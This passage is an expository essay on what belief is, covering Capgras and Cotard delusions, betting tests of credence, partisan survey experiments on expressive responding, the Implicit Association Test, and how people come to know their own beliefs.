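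Gregory Currie thinks such a patient is only imagining that his wife is gone, and mistakes this for believing it. That would explain why evidence doesn't move him, why he doesn't search for her, and why he is nonetheless sincere. According to *Imagination and delusion*, Currie holds that people normally tell their imaginings from their beliefs partly by keeping track of what they have made up. A patient who loses track could take an imagined impostor for a real one. But healthy people also sometimes come to believe what they first knew they were imagining. A patient with this difficulty could easily do the same, so Currie may be right about how a delusion begins even if it later becomes a belief.

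Bortolotti, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argue that delusions are beliefs. Many patients act on them. In one review of 260 people with Capgras delusion, 18 per cent had attacked the supposed impostor. Most patients admitted to hospital with delusions do something that the delusion would help to explain. Ordinary political beliefs can also survive strong evidence against them, so resistance to evidence doesn't distinguish delusions from beliefs. Bayne and Pacherie add that therapists treat patients as believers and invite them to question whether the claim is true. They don't extend their view to every delusion, and Noordhof, in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, calls this more limited position weak doxasticism. According to Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), some of those who think that delusions are beliefs don't consider delusions irrational.

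Both sides of the debate over whether delusions are beliefs have tended to agree that delusions don't respond to evidence. Opponents conclude that delusions aren't beliefs, while Bortolotti, Bayne and Pacherie conclude that beliefs don't have to respond to evidence. Flores rejects the shared assumption, pointing out that patients often try to reconcile the evidence with their delusions. One woman who said that she was dead admitted that she could feel her heart beating, but claimed that in her case alone this didn't show that she was alive. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang, who had the same delusion, recalls avoiding evidence that she was alive because it pointed to her insanity. She would have had little reason to avoid evidence that couldn't affect her.

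Evidence sometimes weakens a delusion as well as making the patient uncomfortable. Researchers asked LU, another woman who thought she was dead, how she had known that her grandmother was dead. She replied that her grandmother had been motionless, with her eyes closed. LU acknowledged that she herself was moving and talking, and became less certain that she was dead. Within a week her delusion seemed to have gone. Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which therapists help patients to examine the evidence for their delusions, can also weaken their conviction.

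None of this is conclusive. LU is only one patient, and she might have recovered anyway. The therapy's effects are mostly small to medium, and with many delusions it doesn't work at all. In experiments, people with schizophrenia revise their strongly held beliefs less than others do when they meet contrary evidence. But they do revise them somewhat, and the bias isn't confined to their delusions. It would be strange to conclude that they can't revise any of their strong beliefs. *The paradox of delusions* also notes that researchers often describe delusions as beliefs that rest on too little evidence and that no evidence can shift. It seems more accurate to say that many patients respond badly to evidence than that they can't respond to it.

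The truth norm seems to apply to the husband too. Flores quotes a man recovering from Capgras delusion who reasoned that Mary couldn't have suddenly vanished from the room, and that the woman with him knew about things from 40 years before. He said his earlier account was wrong, which people don't usually say about something they have imagined. Currie could reply that the man had mistaken his imagining for a belief, and would naturally correct himself once he recovered. So the remark is some evidence of belief, but not proof. Whether the claim is false matters less. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a delusion could be true, as when a man has a delusion that his partner is unfaithful and she is.

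The husband does worst on the consequences of his claim. If his wife is missing, someone ought to be looking for her. Asking him where she is would help. If he feels he has to give an answer, he at least recognises that his claim has consequences. If he shrugs and asks the "impostor" what is for dinner, the claim seems to have very little connection with the rest of what he thinks.

The husband may well have a belief by Helton's and Flores's standard, but he doesn't have a strict belief, because too little of what he does and expects fits it. A patient who searched the streets for his wife and locked his door against the impostor would come much closer. Flores thinks there is always a fact about whether someone with a delusion has the required capacity, even when it is hard to discover. Schwitzgebel could agree and still say that the husband is somewhere between believing and not believing,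 since a person can have the capacity to give up a claim without living by it.

### Whether the norms belong to belief

Some philosophers object that these norms come from outside belief and so can't explain what belief is. Papineau argues that believing has no special norms of its own. Having true beliefs is often worthwhile, but he thinks this is because of other things people value. The manager ought to get the opening date right because the staff and readers depend on her, but nobody has to be right about the number of bricks in the library. If Papineau is correct, such norms are not what makes her state a belief.

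It is also hard to say what the truth norm requires. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi criticised the principle that a person ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. Taken literally, it requires everyone to believe every truth, including the one about the bricks and even truths that nobody could correctly believe. "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" may be true, but it would stop being true as soon as somebody believed it. Papineau thinks that a truth norm can be stated coherently and doubts only that anyone can defend it. Talking about correctness instead avoids the difficulty, since a false belief can be incorrect without anyone having a duty to believe all truths.

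Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that a norm has to guide people, and that norms of rationality don't seem to guide anyone's beliefs. Someone who sees that the coffee pot is empty stops believing that there is coffee without thinking about any rule. Helton replies that a norm can be "a measuring tape, not a whip", useful for judging beliefs even if nobody follows it. This is a fair answer to Glüer and Wikforss, but it doesn't help against Papineau, because a standard for judging beliefs need not be part of what makes them beliefs.

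Flores has a better reply to him. A heart that pumps too little blood is failing because hearts are for pumping blood, whether or not anyone cares. Similarly, if beliefs depend on a capacity whose function is to respond to evidence, then a belief that doesn't respond to the evidence is failing by the standard set by that function. Flores admits that this is a weak kind of norm, since even if the function of a murderer is to murder, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to murder.

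This makes the norm part of belief, but the norm then amounts to much less than philosophers such as Wedgwood had in mind. A functionalist could describe the same capacity without mentioning norms. The disagreement matters for what belief is, but it makes little difference to how someone would find out whether the manager believes the 1 September date. They would still have to check whether she becomes less sure of it when she is calm and hears that the windows will be late.

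## Behavioural tests: bets, payments and time pressure

The manager may not tell her colleagues whether she has become less sure of the date. Her actions seem a better guide, but they depend on what she wants as well as what she believes. Suppose she pays a caterer a non-refundable deposit of $400 for a party in the reopened library on 2 September. If having the food there is worth $2,000 to her, she should book as long as she puts the chance of an opening above 20 per cent, because 0.2 × $2,000 is $400. If it is worth only $500, she should book only above 80 per cent. A colleague who hears about the deposit can't tell whether she trusts the date or is just very anxious to feed her guests.

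He could work out her confidence if he knew how much the party mattered to her. But the obvious way to find that out is to see what she will pay for it, and that depends on how likely she thinks the opening is. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how an observer could work out both from someone's preferences across a large enough set of gambles, provided those preferences are consistent. Hardly anyone's are, so researchers usually take a shortcut and offer money, which nearly everyone wants.

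### Reading confidence off a bet

Suppose the colleague offers the manager a bet in which she gains r dollars if the library opens on 1 September and loses 1 dollar if it doesn't. Call her credence that it will open c. On average she can expect to gain

c × r − (1 − c) × 1 = c × (r + 1) − 1.

This is positive when c is greater than 1/(r + 1). If she cares only about the money, she should take the bet when c is above that threshold and refuse it when c is below.

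The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two sums, so the stakes can be any size. If the colleague puts up $5 against her $20, r is 5/20, or 0.25, and the threshold is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If he puts up only $2, r is 0.1 and the threshold is about 0.91. A manager who takes the first bet and refuses the second has a credence between 0.8 and about 0.91. If her credence is only 0.6, she should refuse both bets and accept only if he puts up more than about $13.

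The bet separates belief from acceptance fairly well, since a manager who has only accepted the date has no reason to risk her own $20 on it. But a bet only works if both sides can check the outcome, as they could if the head of department bet on whether her staff will ring her during two weeks' leave. No event would settle a bet with Kaipeng about whether death is bad.

Even with a clear outcome, the threshold holds only for someone who cares only about the money and gives every dollar won or lost the same weight. Many people dislike losing more than they like winning. If losing $20 would hurt the manager as much as winning $40 would please her, the bet is worth taking only if c × 5 is greater than (1 − c) × 40, which raises the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.89. With a credence of 0.85, she would turn down a bet that pays her $1.25 on average. She might also refuse because she suspects that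 the colleague has been talking to the window supplier.

Loyalty can push her the other way. Suppose that she and the colleague each put up $1, with the builders listening, and that backing them in public is worth 50 cents to her whether she wins or loses. If c is her credence, she should then bet on them whenever c − (1 − c) + 0.5 is above zero, which means at any credence over 0.25, rather than the 0.5 she would need without the audience. Raising the stakes to $100 each makes the 50 cents trivial and brings the threshold back to almost exactly 0.5, but $100 is enough to make a cautious person refuse any bet. The colleague can check for caution by also offering her the other side of the bet. If she won't risk $100 at even odds either for the opening or against it, the colleague can learn little from her refusals about what she expects.

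### Two dollars for the unemployment rate

Political scientists have used money to find out what party supporters really believe about matters of fact. In 1988, pollsters asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. Either partisans had different beliefs about unemployment, or some of them were using the question to say what they thought of Reagan. Researchers call the second possibility *expressive responding*, or partisan cheerleading when people knowingly give a wrong answer to support their side.

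If cheerleading explains the gap between the parties, rewarding accuracy should shrink it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tested this in two experiments, one in a 2008 national election survey and one with online workers in 2012. Payment cut the gap by slightly more than half.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran a similar test on nationally representative samples of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each person estimated five figures, such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. A random group earned $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. George W. Bush was president both times, so estimates that made the economy look too good flattered the Republicans, and those that made it look too bad flattered the Democrats. Bias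 was the share of errors that flattered the respondent's party minus the share that did the opposite. It was 11.5 percentage points (39.6 − 28.1) without payment and 6.1 with it. The difference of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large.

In 2008, a third group received no money, only an on-screen message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. The message worked about as well as the $2. Each row of the table covers between 200 and 250 partisans.

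| 2008 survey | Errors flattering own party | Correct answers | Errors flattering the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Appeal for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

Two dollars is unlikely to make anyone abandon a figure they firmly believe. The experiments are therefore evidence that the gap does not consist entirely of settled partisan beliefs, and that people's ordinary answers don't always reflect what they believe.

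People who knew a lot about politics changed their answers the most. Without an incentive, they gave more biased answers than people who knew little, which would be strange if the bias came from ignorance. With an incentive, the link between knowledge and bias disappeared. Cheerleading would explain this well, since only someone with a fair idea of the right answer can decide to give a different one. Naming Bush in the questions also seemed to halve the effect of the incentives, although this might be due to chance.

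### Swapping one guess for another

The middle row of the table suggests that payment doesn't bring out what people believed all along. After the appeal for accuracy, respondents made fewer errors in their own party's favour, but hardly any more of their answers were correct. Those errors were mostly replaced by errors in the other party's favour, so the respondents who made them can't have been hiding the right figure.

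Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate. If she is in a hurry, she may reason that a Republican is in the White House, so unemployment must be high. If accuracy matters to her, she may notice that this rule is poor and try another. Both answers are guesses, and she believed neither before she was asked.

Paying people for correct answers could reduce partisan bias even if they are only guessing. Suppose 90 Democrats know nothing about a figure and have to call it too high, about right or too low. Without payment, 50 follow the partisan rule and overstate the problem, 20 happen to be right and 20 understate it. With payment, they drop the rule and split evenly, 30 to each answer. The bias, counted as the number who overstate the problem minus the number who understate it, falls from 30 to zero. Correct answers rise from 20 to 30, even though nobody knew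 or concealed anything.

Paying only for correct answers encourages guessing, because a wrong answer loses nothing. People do best by giving whichever answer seems most likely, whether their credence in it is 0.95 or 0.35. In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues therefore also paid people who answered "don't know". Suppose a right answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 40 cents. Someone who answers anyway could gain 60 cents more or lose the 40, so r is 1.5 and, by the betting formula, she should answer only if her credence in her best guess is above 1/2.5, or 0.4. Paying for "don't know" shrank the gap between the parties further, so some of the partisan answers given when only correct answers were paid came from people who were aware that they didn't know.

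People can also change their answers for money without changing their minds or guessing about the world. Someone who thinks the government fakes its unemployment figures can still report the official rate to collect $2, much as Karen wrote what her physics examiner wanted about the earth and the sun. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking explicitly for the official rate, but the answer then shows only what the respondent thinks that rate is.

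*Expressive Survey Responding*, a 2022 review, concluded that the evidence for insincere answers on divisive political matters is "limited and ambiguous". This is fair for payment experiments taken alone. They show that payment can change an answer, but further evidence is needed to show whether the person held a different belief all along.

One way to get that evidence is to ask people how sure they are. About half of the Americans who endorse the claim that fraud cost Donald Trump the 2020 election are confident that it is true, while the rest only suspect that it probably is. The confident group also tends to give the same answer when asked again later, as one would expect of a lasting belief rather than a guess made up for the interview.

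### Two photographs of a crowd

A survey can rule out guessing by showing people the right answer. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much smaller crowd than Barack Obama's. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days. Everyone saw an unlabelled photograph of each crowd. Half had to match the photographs to the presidents, and the rest only had to say which photograph showed more people.

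| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People who had never seen the pictures had to guess at the first question, and a Trump supporter might sincerely guess that the fuller one was Trump's. To answer the second question, people only had to look at the pictures. The 3 per cent of non-voters who got it wrong give a rough idea of how many people misread such a question or click carelessly. That leaves about 12 per cent of Trump voters who seem to have chosen the emptier photograph out of loyalty.

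Calling this lying would be slightly misleading, because a liar wants to be believed, and these respondents could hardly have hoped to deceive researchers who had the same photographs. They may have been using the question to show whose side they were on. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker gave the similar example of a diner who has a terrible meal but an excellent waiter. If the comment card asks only about service, she may give the service a low rating to complain about the food. Adding a question about the food makes her more honest about the waiter. A few Trump voters might also have suspected a trick and based their answers on how they imagined the crowds.

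Ross and Levy, in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, describe widespread agreement that the photographs provide compelling evidence of expressive responding, even among researchers who disagree on most other points in the debate. When they repeated the study years later, they found the same pattern but a smaller effect, according to *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The result shows that cheerleading happens, but not that it is common, since 85 per cent of Trump voters gave the right answer and few political claims are as easy to check.

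Researchers can also rule out guessing by asking people about their own past behaviour. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, some Florida Republicans told pollsters that they didn't usually vote by mail, although official records showed that they did. Forgetting might account for some wrong answers, but it doesn't explain why the errors favoured the party's position.

### How much partisan error is insincere

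Researchers have tried payments, appeals, pledges and other techniques on American partisans in dozens of experiments. Across 44 of them, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed on average by about 19 per cent of the length of the answer scale when questions were asked in the ordinary way, and by about 14 per cent with the techniques. The techniques therefore removed roughly a quarter of the gap, which was not enormous to begin with. Both leading explanations, cheerleading and biased guessing, predict larger effects among strong partisans and educated people, who should have more reason or more ability to give slanted answers. On the whole, though, their answers didn't change more than other people's.

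Recent results are mixed. After Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats and Republicans rapidly swapped opinions about the state of the economy, and many observers doubted that either side meant what they said. The political scientist Matthew Graham tested whether they did in an experiment in April and May 2025, which Dolan (2025) described in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. More than 2,800 adults predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government hadn't yet released, so they couldn't look up the answers, as people in earlier experiments could try to do. Some of them could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

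Republicans' predictions were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be chance. The money had some effect, since people who could earn it took longer and searched online more, but they still disagreed. Graham also had participants write down their thoughts before answering, and those who could earn the bonus gave much the same reasons as everyone else. He concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, though the experiment can't exclude a small amount of cheerleading. According to Dolan, Graham wasn't surprised, since about 40 per cent of the earlier published estimates had also found no effect.

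But when economists paid people for accurate forecasts of inflation alone, the partisan gap fell by about 70 per cent. The two parties' average forecasts no longer differed significantly, although the spread of their forecasts still did. Nobody has explained why payment had so little effect in one experiment and so much in the other. The safest conclusion is that its effect depends on what people are asked.

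Using daily Gallup polls, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that people's answers followed their politics most closely on questions about society as a whole, and less closely on questions about personal finances. This is consistent with either account of partisan answers. People don't need a partisan rule to work out whether they can afford their rent, and giving a false answer about it is a weaker way to express a view of the president.

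Even a completely sincere prediction would not be enough to establish belief in the strict sense. Someone who earns $2 by correctly predicting inflation has shown which figure she thinks is most likely, but not whether she also acts on it, for example by putting off buying a car.

### Answers about a story

Offering money for accurate answers helps only when people can choose between two answers, so it doesn't help with someone who sincerely gives the official answer but unknowingly reasons with another. Price pointed out in his Gifford Lectures that people often draw conclusions without noticing. If he believed that a colleague had left for New York two days ago, he would be surprised to meet him in Oxford that evening, even though he had never consciously inferred that the man couldn't be back so soon. Psychologists can look for such inferences by giving people a story and seeing what they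 add to it.

Justin Barrett and Frank Keil tested university students' ideas about God in 1996. On a questionnaire, students typically said that God can do any number of things at once and doesn't have to be in a particular place. They also heard short stories, including one in which a boy swimming alone gets his leg stuck between rocks and prays for help. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world, but soon responds by moving one of the rocks. The students then had to say which pieces of information the story had contained. They often misremembered it as saying that God had finished answering the other prayer before turning to the boy, which a God who can do any number of things at once wouldn't need to do.

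The students thought they were taking a memory test, so they had no reason to lie or to show loyalty to a church. Their mistakes tended to make God more like a person who can do only one thing at a time, so they weren't random guesses. The remaining explanation is a competing intuition about how agents behave, which people use to fill in gaps when they aren't thinking about theology. When Barrett and Keil drew attention to the students' theological beliefs, the students made God less human in the stories. So the stated doctrine has some influence on reasoning, at least when it is fresh in the mind.

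The stories may cause part of the effect, because they narrate one event after another and the phrase "before long" could prompt the reader to imagine a delay. A student who makes the mistake with these stories might not make it when deciding whether to pray at a busy time of day. The result also doesn't show that the doctrine is a separate attitude, such as Van Leeuwen's religious credence, because people have the same trouble with well-established science.

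### True or false, as fast as possible

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel showed this in 2012 by asking 150 students to judge 200 scientific statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics, germs and fractions. For some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the earth", science and a child's untutored view give the same answer. Others used the same ideas, but the two views give different answers. An example is "The earth revolves around the sun", which a child who watches the sky would reject.

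In all ten subjects, students were slower and less accurate on the statements that contradicted early intuitions. Lying and cheerleading are poor explanations, because students gain nothing socially by hesitating over statements about the solar system. Ignorance alone doesn't fit well either, because students also took longer over statements they got right. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning a scientific theory suppresses the earlier one without erasing it. A more modest explanation is that people have had less practice with the counterintuitive statements. Matching the ideas within each pair of statements makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people hear some true sentences far more often than others.

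A slower answer can be what someone really believes, even when a faster intuition conflicts with it. A student who needs an extra moment to agree that the earth goes round the sun will still use that fact to explain the seasons, and would bet heavily on it. Her delay resembles the hesitation of the visitor on the glass walkway, who keeps walking. Time pressure is good at detecting an intuition, but finding out how widely it affects her reasoning takes other evidence, such as what she predicts when a problem doesn't resemble anything in the textbook.

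### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known test based on speed, the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), is about attitudes to groups of people. Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced it in 1998. In the version about race, a person uses two keys to sort faces as black or white and words as pleasant or unpleasant. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and black faces share the other with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Someone who sorts faster in the first round associates white faces more strongly with pleasant words, and the difference in speed gives the score.

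People who would never admit to a prejudice on a questionnaire can't easily hide it on this test, although those who know how it works can fake a better score by slowing down on purpose. But the test measures an association, not belief in a particular proposition. Someone might link black faces with unpleasant words because she dislikes black people, or because she has read a great deal about how badly others treat them.

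The scores are also poor predictors of what a particular person will do. When Greenwald and his colleagues pooled the available studies in 2009, they found an average correlation of about 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour or other judgments. Frederick Oswald and his colleagues pooled studies of race and ethnicity in 2013 and found a correlation of about 0.15, no better than for ordinary questionnaires. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 7 per cent and 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Part of the reason is that people who take the test twice often get noticeably different scores, with a typical correlation of around 0.5 between the two.

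Because the correlation is weak, the IAT is a poor way to find out what one person believes, though the associations can still do harm, since a small bias can add up over thousands of decisions. Patrick Forscher and his colleagues reviewed nearly 500 experiments in 2019 and found that procedures could shift scores on such tests a little, with no sign that behaviour shifted as a result. If Juliet's department wanted to know whether she underrates black students, it would learn very little from her score. It would learn much more by having her mark one batch of essays with the names on and a comparable batch with the names removed.

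## Observing oneself: how a person can find out what they believe

Juliet could try that experiment on herself. If a colleague hid the names on half of the essays she grades, she could compare the grades she gave with and without names, and learn about her own opinions the way her department would. But people seldom study themselves like this, and when someone asks whether they believe something, they usually answer without checking.

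Suppose Nora lent her brother $3,000 last summer, and he promised to repay it by 31 March. In January their mother asks Nora whether she believes he will. If Nora thinks about her brother, who has a new job and gave his word, she will probably say yes. But she could also consider her own behavior. She has left the money out of her spring budget and changes the subject when her husband mentions the loan, so she may well say no.

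### Looking at the world to learn about the mind

Philosophers call the first approach the *transparency method*, because Nora looks through her belief to whatever it is about. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review essay on a book by the philosopher Alex Byrne, opens with the best-known description of the method, by Gareth Evans. Evans says that if someone asked him whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would consider exactly the same things as if they had asked whether there would be one.

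It isn't obvious why this should work. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that political turmoil in Eastern Europe doesn't seem to indicate anything about a person's beliefs, and that Evans did very little to explain how the method could give anyone knowledge of them.

In his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Byrne explains this by treating the method as an inference from a fact about the world to a fact about oneself. Nora would reason, "He will repay the loan, so I believe that he will repay the loan." This is a bad argument, since many things are true that Nora has no beliefs about. But nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing it, so anyone who reasons this way reaches a true conclusion, even if the premise is false and they had no reason to accept it. For example, a man who trusts a fortune-teller's promise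 that he will meet a beautiful stranger can know that he believes it.

The inference also works only for one's own beliefs. Nora can't conclude that her husband expects the money just because she thinks it is coming. Byrne admits that none of this proves the method gives knowledge. He thinks it is how people ordinarily form opinions about their own beliefs, so critics need to show what is wrong with it.

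Richard Moran thinks the method matters for a different reason. When Nora tells her mother that she believes her brother will pay, she commits herself to its being true, rather than reporting a fact about herself as she might report her height, and her mother can ask for her reasons. Moran thinks that in the central cases people know what they believe because they make up their minds. Byrne objects that people have often made up their minds long before. He knows he believes that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because he recalls that Obama was born there, without weighing any evidence.

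### Finding a belief or forming one

In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) argues that the method often creates the judgment it is supposed to reveal. She compares it to checking whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them and, if you succeed, concluding that they are. The conclusion will be true, but you still won't know whether they were wiggling when someone asked. If Nora has avoided thinking about the loan since the summer, she may form a view of it only while answering her mother.

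Nora could try to prevent this by using only information she already has. Gertler's example is whether there are bicycles on the moon. Most adults have never considered the question, but they can say no at once from what they know about the moon, and it seems natural to say that they already believed there were none. By contrast, someone who looks out of the window to find out whether she believes it is raining learns about the weather and may learn nothing about what she believed a moment earlier. But to follow this rule, Nora has to keep track of what was already in her mind, so she is no longer attending only to the world.

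Byrne replies that he never claimed the method could show what someone believed before they used it. This is a fair defence of what he proposed, but Nora's mother probably wants to know whether Nora has been counting on the money, not just what she thinks when she answers. Gertler has another case, in which timing isn't the problem.

In Gertler's example, Nick's family brought him up to believe that spilling salt causes bad luck unless you throw a pinch over your shoulder. He now knows that this is superstition, and if someone asks whether he believes it, he considers the evidence and firmly says no. Yet when he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw some over his shoulder. When he feels self-destructive, he spills salt on purpose and skips the ritual, much as another person might drive too fast. Nick's case is harder to dismiss than a shudder on a glass walkway because his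 attitude leads him to do opposite things depending on whether he wants good luck or bad, as a belief would.

Nick could detect the attitude by picturing the salt falling from his hand and noticing what he feels, but he won't find it by considering whether spilling salt brings bad luck. Gertler counts the attitude as a belief. Gendler would call it an alief, but Gertler says their disagreement is mostly verbal.

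The method can also disturb the belief that someone is looking for. Gertler's Lucy has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder, and has good evidence for it. When somebody asks her about the future, she happens to be worried about money, remembers that he earns very little from playing the piano, and says she doubts they will ever marry. Gertler bases the case loosely on research by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft. They found that people who list reasons for their feelings about a partner tend to pick reasons that are easy to put into words, and then often change their feelings to match. So the way Lucy tries to find out whether she believes they will marry might make her stop believing it.

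In 1978 the Cambridge philosopher D. H. Mellor gave an account of conscious belief that helps to describe these mistakes. He tied belief to action, and held that assenting to a proposition is believing that one believes it. On this account Nora's silent "he'll pay" is an opinion about herself, and her spring budget is evidence against it. The definition has two difficulties: Nora's thought seems to be entirely about her brother, and a small child can agree that there is a dog in the garden before she has any idea of what a belief is. But even without the definition, we can accept Mellor's practical point that when Nora assents, she will normally take herself to believe that her brother will pay, and she can be wrong about that.

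### When it makes sense to say "but I don't believe it"

Nora would sound very odd if she said of her brother, "He will pay me back, but I don't believe he will." This is Moore's paradox. In a second version, "He will pay me back, but I believe he won't," the speaker admits to having a false belief rather than just lacking a true one. Both remarks are puzzling because they can be true. Her brother may be going to pay while Nora doubts it, and her mother could say so without sounding odd. Nora herself could say in April, "He was going to pay all along, and I didn't believe it."

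One common explanation is that Nora presents herself as believing the first half by asserting it, and then denies believing it in the second half. The transparency method suggests another. If she settles whether she believes that her brother will pay by settling whether he will, she can't answer yes to one question and no to the other. She could give different answers only by consulting evidence about herself, as she might about someone else. Moran calls people in this position estranged from their own beliefs. Nora's mother could reasonably object to an answer reached this way, because she asked what Nora thinks and Nora gave her a prediction of her own behaviour.

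Sometimes, though, the most accurate thing a person can say is that a claim is false but they believe it. Nick might tell a friend that spilling salt doesn't bring bad luck but that he believes it does. On Gertler's account, he is reporting a judgment he is making now and a lasting disposition that conflicts with it. She notes that people say such things fairly often in therapy, for instance about a grudge they know is unjustified, and then often try to get rid of the attitude. The philosophers Nishi Shah and David Velleman call the thought irrational. Gertler agrees that an ideally rational person would never need to have it, but she thinks Nick may deserve credit for facing the conflict.

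Gertler seems right about this, if Nick has separate evidence for each half. The history of people who spilled salt and came to no harm supports the first half, and his behaviour at the table supports the second. A speaker who announced both without evidence for the second would only be confusing.

Nora can't tell from the mismatch alone whether her judgment or her caution is mistaken. She might conclude that her brother is reliable and put the $3,000 back in her budget. But she may be cautious because of something she hasn't put into words, such as his recent habit of not answering her calls, and in that case she should change her judgment. The card players likewise began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them.

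### Learning about oneself as an observer would

Nora's budget is an example of the second approach, in which people infer their beliefs from what they say, do, feel and expect. Ryle thought people find out about themselves much as they find out about others. The main difference, in his view, is that they have more evidence about themselves, since they are always present and can overhear their own silent remarks.

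The psychologist Daryl Bem turned this idea into *self-perception theory*. He held that when people's feelings are weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an outside observer. A man asked whether he likes brown bread may reply that he supposes he does, since he is always eating it.

In a 1965 study, Bem had people answer questions about themselves truthfully under a light of one colour and falsely under a light of another. Then, with one light or the other on, they said aloud that particular cartoons were funny or unfunny. Afterwards, their opinions of the cartoons tended to agree more with what they had said under the light for truthful answers. They seem to have found their own remarks more believable when made under that light, as a listener would.

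Bem also returned to the 1959 experiment in which people were paid $1 or $20 to describe dull tasks as fun. He played 75 students a recording that described one participant and asked them to estimate, on a scale from −5 to +5, how much the participant had enjoyed the tasks.

| Payment for saying that the tasks were fun | Participants' own ratings, 1959 | Estimates by Bem's listeners, 1967 |
|---|---|---|
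| $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |
| Nobody asked them to say it | −0.45 | −1.56 |

The listeners thought that the man who praised the tasks for a dollar must have liked them better than the man who did it for twenty. They had no access to any discomfort either man might have felt about misleading someone. The participants could have reached their own ratings by the same reasoning, but the study doesn't show that they did. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper produced evidence against this explanation in 1974. They gave students a harmless pill before asking them to write an essay against their own views. Normally, students who had chosen to write the essay moved towards the view it defended, but those who expected the pill to make them tense did not. An observer who read the essay would draw the same conclusion about the writer's views with or without the pill, so a feeling of tension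 seems to play some part in the change.

Self-perception theory fits better when people have no settled view. In 1981 Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin gave students questionnaires about their treatment of the environment. By varying whether items asked about doing something "frequently" or "on occasion", they led some students to report many green habits and others to report many wasteful ones. Students whose thoughts and feelings about the environment had been inconsistent then described themselves as greener or less green to match, while those with consistent attitudes hardly changed how they described themselves.

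Peter Carruthers goes much further than Bem. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people always interpret themselves when they identify their beliefs, usually too fast to notice. If the words "he's good for it" run through Nora's head, she has to interpret them, as she would if her husband had said them. She might mean them, or she might be rehearsing what to tell her mother. This is convincing in Nora's case, but less so in easier ones. She knows she believes her brother has a job without having to wonder what she meant by anything.

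Quassim Cassam's distinction between trivial and substantial self-knowledge explains why the transparency method and self-observation can both seem obvious. Knowing that you believe you are wearing socks is trivial, because it is unimportant and you could hardly be wrong. Substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing whether you are generous, takes evidence, and people often prefer one answer to another. Cassam thinks the transparency method would suit a creature that always believed what its reasons supported. People sometimes believe things their reasons don't support, so when it matters what they believe, they often have to look at how they live to find out.

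### Mistaken reasons and borrowed opinions

People aren't always good observers of themselves. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its effect when the researchers suggested it. A similar study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the one on the right. The researchers concluded that people explain their choices by guessing at plausible causes, much as an onlooker would. They conceded that some shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking silly.

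*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can know that one pair looks best to her without knowing why. Similarly, Nora may be right that she trusts her brother but wrong that his new job is the reason.

People may also know more about how they choose than the stockings experiment suggests. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared each person's description with the process that best explained that person's choices. Morris presents the results as a challenge to the view that people have little insight into how they decide.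 They are compatible with the older result, because people who compare flats by rent and size are thinking about those features, whereas nobody choosing stockings was thinking about where they lay on the table.

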